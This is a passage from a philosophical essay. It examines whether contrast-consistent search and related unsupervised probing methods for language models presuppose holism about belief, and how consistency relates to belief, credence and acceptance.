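Hess and Levine propose training probes on L* for many related events at once, with several wordings of each statement, a probe for each of several layers, and a separate term to reward decisiveness. They worked through the method on a different task, guessing a missing letter in a word by combining two sets of letter statistics, so its value for finding beliefs is still a conjecture. Writing the extra constraints correctly also takes care. *CCS on compound sentences* suggests penalising the squared gap between the probability of a conjunction and the product of the probabilities of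 its parts, but the two should be equal only if the parts are independent. If the bakery closes on Mondays and only on Mondays, and Ana has lost track of the days, she might have a credence of 0.5 in *closed*, 0.5 in *Monday* and 0.5 in both together. These credences are coherent, but the suggested term would penalise them because the product of the first two is 0.25.

Hänni raises the more practical difficulty that ordinary language blurs the difference between supposing p and then saying q, asserting *p and q*, and asserting *if p then q*. A model might process a sentence as one of these while the constraint assumes another. Hänni therefore suggests applying only selected rules to selected sentences, such as statements about whether a famous building's height falls within a certain range.

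Another method links statements much more widely without using much more logic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels rather than a direction in the activations. Their score rewards labels that the model can predict from all the other labels, so every label bears on every other. It also subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as both true. This rule about sums also distinguishes true from false, since two different answers can both be false but not both true. On TruthfulQA, with Llama 3 70B, the method did as well as training on the correct labels.

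Wen and colleagues also tested a case designed to fail, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This labelling is simple and consistent, but the method recovered it no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Even with every label tied to all the others, the result depended on which patterns already came naturally to the model.

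### Comparing the constraints with holism

CCS does treat its pairs as a group in one respect, because it fits a single direction to all of them. Changing some pairs can therefore change the verdicts on others. But this concerns how the model stores information and how the researcher weighs the evidence. It doesn't logically constrain what the model may believe about bakeries given what it believes about rain, and it's no more controversial than weighing claims about comets together.

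CCS doesn't assume content holism either. A researcher using it never has to work out what a state inside the model is about. They write "The bakery is closed today", run it through the model, and treat the result as a verdict on that sentence. This assumes that the model processes English words with roughly their usual meanings, but atomists, molecularists and holists can all accept that and disagree about the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists, among the theories that seem to lead to holism, the view that a word's meaning lies in its distribution across a body of text, which is usually associated with language models. CCS would run the same way whether or not that view was correct.

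Attitude holism is the serious candidate for what the probes presuppose, since it says that nothing is a belief outside a largely coherent pattern. But negation consistency requires much less than this. Of the 256 labellings that satisfy it, only four are fully coherent. That comparison may be unfair, because Davidson allows for ordinary irrationality and asks only that beliefs mostly cohere. Suppose, then, that a coherent labelling may have the labels swapped in one of its eight pairs. Each coherent labelling and its eight variants form a group of nine, and the groups don't overlap, so 4 × 9 = 36 labellings pass the relaxed test. The other 220 satisfy negation consistency but fail the relaxed test.

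In the earlier example, Ana supposedly believes that the bakery is closed but expects to buy a loaf there in five minutes. A probe could mark both beliefs as true without violating negation consistency, since neither is the negation of the other. Marking both as true would also satisfy full coherence in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", unless the researcher also specified that buying a loaf there requires the bakery to be open. Davidson's web includes many ordinary beliefs about how the world works, and none of the constraints here requires them.

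The requirement in CCS is closer to a molecular view. To count as marking a statement true, a direction must mark one other statement, its negation, false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for words, in which the meaning of "if … then" depends on "not" and "or" but not on the rest of the language. An atomist could reject even this condition on belief, since atomism allows a system to believe both that the bakery is closed and that it isn't.

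Critics of the molecular view about meaning call it unstable, because once some connections matter, it is hard to say why the rest don't. This worry has less force against CCS, because negation provides a principled place to stop. The negation of *not p* is just *p* again, so it doesn't lead to further statements. The pressure to include more connections begins with conjunction. Any proposition built from p and q can be expressed using only "and" and "not", so a researcher who applied the rules for both to all 16 propositions would get full coherence and be left with the four possible worlds.

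Hess and Levine's proposal does come close to attitude holism. They suggest that if L* is near zero, we might say that the model has beliefs about the claims in question, and that if L* is large, it may not have any. They also allow that a large L* could mean the probes missed the right features. But their test applies only to the statements the researcher chose to include. The credences 0.7 and 0.6 are coherent on their own, but adding a credence of 0.1 in the conjunction makes the set incoherent. The same model could therefore count as having beliefs about the bakery and the weather on the shorter list but not on the longer one.

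## How far do the logical constraints decide what is found?

A method can require coherence without that affecting its results much. If nearly every candidate meets the requirement, something else must determine which one the method finds, and a requirement that excludes so little can hardly commit the method to a theory of belief. Farquhar and colleagues argue that CCS is such a method. They prove that its loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions, and they report experiments in which CCS found a feature other than truth.

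### Any feature of the questions will do

Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that outputs p⁺ = h(q) for the text ending in "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) for the text ending in "No". The first theorem is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss. The proof takes two lines:

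consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0, since one of the two numbers is always 0

The averaged answer is also h(q). "Is the bakery closed today?" has 22 letters, so the probe confidently answers "Yes". "Is it raining?" has 11, so it confidently answers "No". As in the earlier counting argument, negation consistency leaves one free choice per pair, and the loss is zero whatever those choices are. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ zero-loss sets of answers, and only one of them is correct on every question.

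The second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs, and uses the corrected loss, which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Any probe can be changed to give any list of desired answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the one on the list, a researcher subtracts both of its outputs from 1. The outputs (0.9, 0.2), for example, become (0.1, 0.8). The averaged probability of "Yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15, but the loss stays at 0.02. We already saw that reversing every answer at once leaves this loss unchanged. The theorem shows that reversing any selection of answers does too.

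These results concern the loss, however, and CCS searches only for linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that a linear probe can express an arbitrary feature or that training would find it. Linearity may not exclude much on the training questions. With 4,096 activations per text and 1,000 pairs, a linear probe has more weights than texts to fit, so it can generally fit almost any labelling. But a probe that had only memorised an arbitrary labelling would be useless on new questions, and the probes of Burns and colleagues worked on new datasets. Their success needs some other explanation, such as a feature that the model represents.

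Hänni had anticipated part of the problem. Hänni compares CCS to Ramsification, which defines a theory's new terms as whatever makes its statements most nearly true. If a theory says that electrons have charge and cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" mean whatever best fits those statements. Hänni suspects that some convoluted meaning will always fit well, and suggests considering only features that a trained model has learned because they are useful. Having an even number of letters is probably not such a feature. It remains an empirical question which of the model's features CCS will pick.

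### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the texts. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, and they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, each pair of texts contained the same film review, labelled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the rest. CCS had classified the unaltered reviews well, but its accuracy now fell to 50%, the level of chance. A substantial number of the probes instead separated the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

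This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A direction that only registered "Banana" would give the two texts the same output, and its loss would be high. To get a low loss, a probe needs a feature that combines the word with the label. Suppose we score the label as 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", score the word as 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and multiply:

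| End of the text | Label | Word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product has opposite signs for the two texts in each pair, so a probe that reads it can be both consistent and confident. It also averages zero across the "positive" texts and across the "negative" ones, so subtracting each group's average doesn't remove it. Laurito and colleagues give this explanation of the result and cite evidence that models represent such combinations along separate directions.

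Truth has the same structure. If the third column recorded whether the review was really favourable, the product would be 1 whenever the label was right and −1 whenever it was wrong. The CCS loss does not favour this product over the one involving bananas, but the two can differ in prominence, meaning how much the activations vary along each one's direction.

Laurito and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They group the pairs into clusters by the average of each pair's two sets of activations, then subtract averages within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset. In a cluster containing only Banana pairs, the product is the same as the label, so the subtraction removes it. With random words added to the reviews, this raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, while a supervised probe reached 94%. The probes found something quite different even though only the preparation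 of the activations had changed and the loss was the same.

In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed to her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A T5 model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but it showed a similar pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may simply detect whether her verdict and the label at the end are the same word, so these results don't establish that it had found a representation of what Alice believes.

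The third experiment avoided that shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion of the passage being classified. The task was to choose a passage's topic, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. CCS did well on other topics, so it hadn't failed at the task in general. This is the most worrying of the three results, since nobody had added a telltale word, but it's also the least secure. Two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic, the instruction-trained T5 stayed accurate, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models.

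The wording of the prompt can affect a probe's accuracy even without a distraction. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate, although the logical constraints were the same with and without it. The other models showed no such clear pattern.

### Could one list the candidates?

A defender of CCS can accept all this and reply that the researchers added the bananas on purpose. Ordinary data may contain only a few truth-like features besides the model's own opinion, in which case a researcher could find them all and work out which is which. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this reply to *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns 2022), a companion post to the original paper.

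They answer that there are probably many. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and what various superstitions involve. Each of these sets of opinions could be as consistent as the model's own. Suppose Ana thinks the bakery is closed and her neighbour thinks it is open. A model that can continue either person's diary may represent both opinions, and each opinion gives opposite verdicts on *closed* and *not closed*.

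Adding more logical constraints wouldn't obviously help. They would probably eliminate distractions like Banana and Shed, but a reasonable neighbour's opinions would still satisfy them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods with richer consistency requirements to face the same problem. This is a conjecture about what models represent that their Alice experiments don't settle.

Some evidence suggests that CCS has more than one good solution. According to Farquhar and colleagues, *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* constructs several different probes that all have low loss and high accuracy. That alone doesn't show that the model represents several believers, because different probes could read a single opinion that the model stores redundantly. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to find questions on which the probes disagree and then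 know which answer was the model's.

### How much does the consistency loss add?

If CCS finds a direction mainly because it is prominent, then a method that looks only for prominence should do about as well. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method of this kind, finds the direction along which data vary most. Researchers remove the group averages, subtract a⁻ from a⁺ for each pair, and apply PCA to these differences. They then classify each pair by whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. This method uses no probabilities, so it has no loss that pushes them to sum to one.

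Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA on the contrast pairs was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original results of Burns and colleagues. This suggests that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs rather than the new loss. When Farquhar and colleagues ran both methods on Chinchilla, PCA often did as well or better, and its results varied less across random starts.

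They also found that, in every case, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time would then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But any two decent methods are likely to fail on the same hard reviews, so this extra agreement is weaker evidence than the similar accuracies.

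Farquhar and colleagues go too far when they say that PCA ignores consistency entirely. Let X and Y be the scores of a pair's two texts along some direction, each averaging zero, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Laurito and colleagues expand the quantity that PCA maximises:

variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two texts tend to have scores of opposite sign, which resembles consistency. Suppose every score is 1 or −1. The variance is 4 if the two texts always have opposite scores, 2 if their scores are unrelated, and 0 if they are always the same. So PCA favours directions that give the two texts opposite scores, although nobody wrote a rule requiring this. Its success shows that the CCS formula is unnecessary, but PCA still favours opposite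 scores.

Other replacements for the loss support the same conclusion. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) used a different loss and obtained a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that accuracy improved even though the outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to read as a model's confident credences. Schouten and Bloem turn the search into an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra calculation that gives the best directions directly. They argue that the search should optimise relative contrast consistency, and their version performs about as well as CCS.

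Some of CCS's accuracy may not depend on any search. Farquhar and colleagues follow Roger in comparing CCS with randomly weighted probes. Since no probe can score below 50%, random probes average somewhat more than that, and their average is the fair baseline for judging the CCS loss.

### Do the pairs carry the assumption instead?

With PCA, negation consistency is automatic, even without the loss. Swapping the two texts in a pair turns a⁺ − a⁻ into a⁻ − a⁺, which changes the sign of the score and reverses the verdict, so no direction can label both answers true.

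CCS at least produces separate values for p⁺ and p⁻, which a researcher can check for contradictions. Taking differences loses that information. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same difference as scores of 1 and −1, although in the first case both texts lie towards the "true" end. If one state in a model tracks the bakery being closed and another tracks it being open, and nothing reconciles them, this method will still return a single answer. So the objection that the verdicts cohere by design is even stronger for a method without the loss.

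It's harder to argue that the pairs bring in holism. Every direction gives the two members of a pair opposite labels, so this property can't favour one direction over another. The pairing only directs the search towards whatever changes when the answer changes, as any controlled comparison does. A researcher looking for the difference between French and English could pair each sentence with its translation and apply PCA to the differences. The resulting direction would also give the members of each pair opposite labels, but nobody would conclude that a sentence can be French only as part of a coherent web of sentences.

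When the pairing is used to find truth, it assumes that exactly one answer is right and that being right changes the activations in a similar way in each pair. An atomist can accept both assumptions and treat the result as a judgement about which of two texts the model represents as closer to true. It would be a mistake to then cite the opposite verdicts on the two answers as evidence that the model's beliefs cohere.

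### Methods that use more logic

CCS uses so little logic that its results may be a poor guide to methods that use more. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method by which Wen and colleagues search for labels instead of a direction, has a separate term for contradictions. Its score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, so a small gain in predictability can outweigh a contradiction. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. When two labels conflict, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best one if it raises the score. The search typically begins with eight random labels and adds or revises one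 at a time, sometimes accepting a lower score to avoid getting stuck.

ICM reached 77% accuracy at checking solutions to school maths problems, and CCS reached 67%. On TruthfulQA the figures were 91% and 63%, and on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, they were 68% and 53%. The two methods differ in almost everything, including whether they use a linear probe, so these gaps don't measure the value of extra logical constraints.

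Removing the logical part gives a better test. Without it, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. This useless labelling scores well on predictability because when every other label is "true", "true" is easy to predict. The rule that A and B can't each be better than the other excludes it. Wen and colleagues report that without such rules the best runs are often just as good, but collapses are more common. They attribute most of the success to mutual predictability, and suggest that it enforces complex probabilistic consistencies that simple logical checks can't capture.

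Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability that a model gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. ICM optimises a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so coherence here means how expected the answers are together. In one of their examples, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips, but people who have mayonnaise on one have it on the other. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74, while mustard with ketchup has a probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. Mayonnaise on the burger with ketchup on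 the chips is far less coherent than either, though it breaks no law of logic.

This kind of coherence resembles holism in that every answer bears on every other. But the standard for coherence comes from the probabilities the pretrained model assigns, and logic matters only so far as the model has learned to assign contradictions a low probability. Qiu and colleagues accordingly say that the supervision is already present in the pretrained model. They prove that, among methods that penalise answers for being hard to compress, a certain lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities best match the process that generates the correct answers. They acknowledge that this bound concerns very unfavourable cases and that they haven't compared their method directly with other penalties.

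Qiu and colleagues' experiments are preliminary. They had a small language model answer 100 maths problems, then repeatedly drew new answers based on its answers to the other problems. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% in the best setting. But in early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, and they suspect the process was moving towards highly coherent but less accurate answers. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original distribution. If they're right about the cause, pursuing coherence too hard can reduce accuracy.

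The heaviest use of explicit rules comes from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*. Their verifier, LoVer, chooses among several solutions that a model has written to the same problem. It reads the model's activations after "This is a true answer" and "This is a false answer", as CCS might, but uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Three rules guide its training:

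1. For each solution, the probabilities of the two texts should sum to one, and at least one should be near zero. This is the CCS loss.
2. Solutions with the same final answer should have the same probability of being correct.
3. The probabilities of the different final answers should sum to one, with a further term that discourages spreading them evenly.

LoVer then scores each final answer by adding the probabilities of all the solutions that reach it, or by taking the highest of those probabilities. Using the sum, it averaged about 95% of the accuracy of the same network trained on correct labels, and beat a simple majority vote by 3.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also removed each rule in turn, using Mistral-7B on school maths (GSM8K) and a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro). The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

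| Rules used | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, highest | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| Without rule 1 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 37.4 |
| Without rule 2 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Without rule 3 | 50.0 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 35.4 |

When LoVer adds up probabilities, popular answers have an advantage whatever the rules are, and removing a rule lowers the score by less than four points. When it relies on the highest probability, removing the first or third rule lowers the score on GSM8K by more than twelve points, so these rules do affect the result. But the first rule includes the confidence term, which coherence doesn't require, so removing that rule doesn't isolate the effect of negation consistency.

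The other two rules depend mostly on facts about the task. The second holds that at most one group of solutions can be right, because a maths problem has one correct final answer. Little follows from this about how beliefs in general must fit together, and the rule ignores solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The third rule assumes that one of the model's attempts is correct, which Wang and colleagues found to be true for about 91% of GSM8K problems when a stronger model, Qwen-2.5, made ten attempts. Without the third rule, the network tends to give 1 to every text calling an answer true and 0 to every text calling one false, which is perfectly consistent under negation but doesn't help in choosing a solution.

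Even with all three rules, the choice of layer has a large effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, using the highest probability, accuracy was 50.4% with activations from layer 20 of Mistral-7B and 32.2% with activations from layer 25. That gap is larger than the drop in accuracy from removing any one of the rules.

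## Is consistency part of what belief is, or only a clue to it?

Suppose a probe gives "The bakery is closed today" a probability of 0.9 and its negation a probability of 0.8. A researcher who treats consistency as a clue to truth will conclude that the probe is reading the wrong direction. One who treats it as a condition on belief may conclude that the model has no belief about the bakery at all. One who treats it as a norm, which believers ought to meet but sometimes don't, can say that the model has two beliefs and is being irrational. All three could use the CCS loss, because its formula is compatible with each view, but they disagree about what using it assumes and what it means for a probe to pass.

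### Consistency as a clue

Burns and colleagues put the word "beliefs" in quotation marks. Their case for CCS is that few features other than truth are consistent, which doesn't depend on any account of what a belief is. On this reading, consistency is a clue to belief rather than part of what belief is, much as the smell of bread can help you find a bakery without being what makes it one.

Consistency is a weaker clue the more often features that don't track truth are also consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the features a search might return tracks truth, and that all of these are consistent. A consistent feature then has about a 91% chance of tracking truth if one in 1,000 of the others is also consistent, but only about a 9% chance if one in ten is. Nobody knows the real figures, but the work of Farquhar and colleagues makes it hard to assume that false positives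 are rare. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that even probes trained on labelled statements may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

On this reading, it's fine to presuppose that truth is consistent, as long as other evidence could show that the clue has misled us. Burns and colleagues looked for such evidence by testing accuracy and transfer, and by comparing probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which writes the answer. In their test with misleading answers, the decoder probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, but the encoder probe's accuracy held up. So the encoder probe wasn't just reading off the answer the model was about to give.

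A failed search would show much less. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether the text is true and does so while processing it. A model could have learned the bakery's opening hours and still not use them when it processes the sentence.

An atomist can explain why consistency is a clue to belief without mentioning a web of beliefs. If you use a thermometer to answer "Is it above 20 degrees?" and "Is it not above 20 degrees?", you will get opposite answers, because both depend on the height of the same column of mercury. This is no reason to think the thermometer has a coherent system of beliefs. Similarly, a model might have one state that carries the information that the bakery is closed, and might compare each text in a contrast pair with it. One text matches and the other doesn't, so the activations shift in opposite directions. Consistency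 is then a symptom of both verdicts depending on one local state, and it would appear even if the model's representations of the weather were incoherent.

I find no step in this explanation that a holist could fault as a piece of engineering.

The question of why the state is about the bakery remains open. Atomists usually appeal to what Chalmers calls an information principle, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. They would therefore want to know whether the state changes when the prompt mentions new opening hours. They still have to explain how a state can misrepresent something.

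Because CCS tends to miss states that conflict, an atomist should treat its results as a biased sample of the model's beliefs. The bias doesn't matter if the aim is to find some beliefs, but it would make an estimate of how often those beliefs contradict each other unreliable.

### Consistency as a condition

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adapts the interpretivists' demand for coherence to the internal states of language models. It proposes four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, and the CCS loss covers only a small part of them.

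| Condition | What it requires | Where CCS stands |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verdicts are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Absent from the loss; researchers check it with labels |
| Coherence | Verdicts roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences built with words like "and" | The loss covers only the two answers in each pair |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | CCS fits one direction per training set; transfer tests check other subjects |
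| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Absent from the loss; researchers have to intervene on the activations |

Accuracy plays the role that correspondence plays in Davidson's principle of charity. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) also stresses this external constraint.

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence, and these don't all presuppose the same thing. One comes from theory. Decision theorists and interpretivists usually assign credences to every logical combination of a set of propositions, and require those credences to obey the probability axioms. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if beliefs are to explain why a model succeeds, those beliefs should at least approximate our best account of rational credence. But most of the arguments they cite for the axioms concern what credences a rational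 agent would have, so someone could accept them all and still think that an irrational agent has credences.

Another reason is that a researcher who measures the same attitude twice should get the same result. "The bakery is closed and it is raining" and "It is raining and the bakery is closed" should therefore get the same verdict. This is as uncontroversial as requiring a ruler to give the same length from either end. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to be able to infer from a model's strong belief that the bakery is closed that it strongly disbelieves that the bakery is not closed. This is more open to dispute, because it depends on whether disbelieving *not closed* is the same attitude as believing *closed*. If it is, the researcher is again measuring one thing twice. If they are separate states, as an atomist may think, a mismatch could reflect the model's actual attitudes rather than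 a measurement error.

They also argue that coherence lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If a probe gives very different results for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it's hard to say what the model believes. This reason comes closest to attitude holism, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare their coherence condition to Davidson's and Lewis's view that coherence is a precondition for attributing any beliefs. They require less than Davidson, though, because all four of their conditions come in degrees, and there is no point at which a slightly less coherent state stops being a belief. The better a representation meets the conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

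They also agree with Farquhar and colleagues that coherence alone is too weak. Being true in some other possible world is a coherent property, and so is being both true and easy to verify. Accuracy alone is also too weak. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained only for accuracy, fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% on common facts once the test included negated sentences.

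Someone who accepts these conditions can reasonably build one of them into a search. A botanist who defines a tree as having a woody stem can ignore plants without one when looking for trees. But a successful CCS probe shows only that some direction meets a small part of the coherence condition. Accuracy, use and the rest of coherence still need separate evidence.

Chalmers suggests a different condition. He thinks AI systems should obey some version of the principle that if you want something, you will do what you believe will bring it about, because this link between belief, desire and action is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. This requires only some local consistency. If Ana wants bread and believes both that the bakery is open and that it is closed, the principle predicts both that she will go and that she will stay at home. Her beliefs about the bakery therefore have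 to be consistent enough to guide the trip, but her beliefs about medieval history don't have to be consistent at all. CCS doesn't test the link to action, because it doesn't measure what a model does.

Researchers can test behaviour directly, without a probe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some prompts and use it to predict its answers to others, including decisions and bets. A model can fail the interpretivist's condition on this test, because a single degree of belief may not be enough to predict its answers.

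Chalmers also allows for generalised attitudes, which need not be mental states. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat with one sensor can't contradict itself about the temperature, but that is because of its wiring, not a web of beliefs. If a CCS probe finds an attitude only in this sense, its success doesn't commit us to attitude holism, but we also learn little about whether the model believes anything in the sense that interpretivists and their critics disagree about.

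### Consistency as a norm

The arguments for probabilism, the view that credences should obey the probability axioms, fit more naturally with the idea that believers ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether any such obligation applies to language models. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because the standards of rationality don't apply to it.

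For Hofweber and colleagues, the answer depends on what a model's internal states are for. A false belief is defective, they argue, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. Developers first train a language model to predict text. At that stage its states only need to help with prediction, even if they represent the world wrongly. The text is also full of contradictions, so learning it well may mean reproducing them. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training don't generally have beliefs, and that coherence norms don't apply to them. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the same states the aim of representing the world accurately, which makes coherence norms apply. Connecting a model to the world through perception, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might do the same.

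To apply norms about credence, they first need to say what a model's credence is. They ask the model whether something is the case and compare the probability it gives to any form of "yes" with the probability it gives to any form of "no":

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Here as(p) is the total probability of assenting replies and ds(p) that of dissenting ones. Suppose a model is asked whether the bakery is closed, and gives 0.54 to assent, 0.06 to dissent and the rest to evasive replies. Its credence that the bakery is closed is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. Asked whether the bakery is *not* closed, it gives 0.40 to assent and 0.10 to dissent, so its credence that the bakery is not closed is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The two credences sum to 1.7, which this account allows. Hofweber and colleagues say that the link between assenting to a negation and dissenting from the original is at best a norm and shouldn't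 be part of the definition of credence.

They argue that a model that aims at truth should avoid such credences, and their argument is the same kind of accuracy argument that Hess and Levine cite. Replacing 0.9 and 0.8 with the coherent 0.55 and 0.45 would lower the model's total squared error by 0.245, whether or not the bakery is closed.

On this view, building consistency into a probe *is* a fault if the aim is to find out how rational a model is. The averaging step in CCS replaces incoherent credences with coherent ones, as if an examiner corrected Ana's answers before marking them. The same evidence can also support a different conclusion on this view than on the condition reading. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can't report credences that satisfy basic probability axioms. For a strict interpretivist, that is some reason to doubt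 that the models have credences. For Hofweber and colleagues, it could just mean that the models are less rational.

Consistency might not even be a clue to belief. Developers have trained the same model to reproduce contradictory text and to be truthful, so an incoherent answer could come from failing to be truthful or from successfully reproducing the text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these two explanations by training models on text whose degree of incoherence the researchers control.

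The most questionable part of Hofweber and colleagues' account is the claim that training fixes what a state is for. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that evolution selected humans for reproductive success and that we came to track truth as a by-product. If human states can be beliefs despite that history, it's unclear why a model's states couldn't be beliefs when tracking truth helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking truth is different from having truth as a standard, but they would then need to explain how humans acquired the standard. They also admit that human feedback may reward what raters believe instead of what is true.

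Hofweber and colleagues define credence by what a model is likely to answer, and they note that this definition won't work for a model that can lie. Burns and colleagues designed CCS partly for such models. So anyone who wants to treat consistency as a norm for the states that probes find will need a different definition of credence, one that identifies those states without requiring them to be consistent.

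### Acceptance and fragmented belief

Even a representation that is accurate, coherent and useful to the model might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that language models only accept things rather than believe them. Acceptance, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman, means treating something as settled enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. Suppose Ana thinks the bakery will probably be open tomorrow, but ten people are coming to lunch, so she plans as if it will be closed and buys bread today. In her planning, she treats *closed* as true and *not closed* as false, so her planning state would pass a probe's consistency test even though she thinks the bakery will probably be open.

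Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. If the lunch is cancelled, Ana will stop planning around a closed bakery, although she has learned nothing new about its hours. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are far too coarse to detect this difference. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, similarly argue that if probes find information in a model's activations about which statements are true, it is plausible that the model has attitudes of some kind, but this doesn't show that those attitudes are beliefs.

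This is a fair criticism of how researchers use probes, but it doesn't show that probes can't help distinguish belief from acceptance. A researcher could put the same contrast pair into prompts that differ only in what is at stake, then into prompts that differ only in the evidence. If the probe's verdict changed with the stakes but not with the evidence, acceptance would be the better description. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in its own right. The CCS loss doesn't help with that task, because belief and acceptance can satisfy the loss equally well.

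They also worry that beliefs may be fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. If a friend asks Ana, she says that the bakery is closed on Mondays. But when she wants bread on a Monday, she sets off for the bakery out of habit and is surprised to find the door locked. On a fragmented view, she believes both that the bakery is closed on Mondays and that it is open, and each belief guides her in a different context. Chalmers mentions a related option for models whose answers depend on the prompt: they may have no stable beliefs, only something like beliefs relative to a context.

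CCS allows more fragmentation than its emphasis on consistency suggests. The loss compares the two answers to a question within one prompt, not across prompts. If a model treats *closed* as true in a quiz and as false when planning a trip, a probe can report both accurately with zero loss. But a researcher who uses only quiz questions might mistake the beliefs the model uses in quizzes for all of its beliefs. A holist could also accept fragments by requiring a coherent pattern within each one instead of across all of them. This would weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's third reason for coherence, because a fragmented believer doesn't see the world in one way.

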